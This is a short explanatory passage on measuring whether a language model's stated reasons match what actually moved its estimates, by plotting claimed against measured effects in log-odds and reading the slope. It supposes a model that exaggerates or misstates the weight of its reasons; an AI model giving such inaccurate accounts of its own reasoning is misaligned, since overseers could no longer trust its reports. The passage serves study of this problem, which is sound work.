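With many matches, the researchers can plot the measured effects against the claimed ones, both in log-odds. If the claims are accurate, the points should lie close to a line with a slope of 1. If they lie close to a line with a slope of 0.5, the model exaggerates the effects of its reasons by a factor of two but ranks them correctly, so a reader could halve the claimed effects. A slope near zero would mean that the claimed sizes carry almost no information about what moved the estimate.
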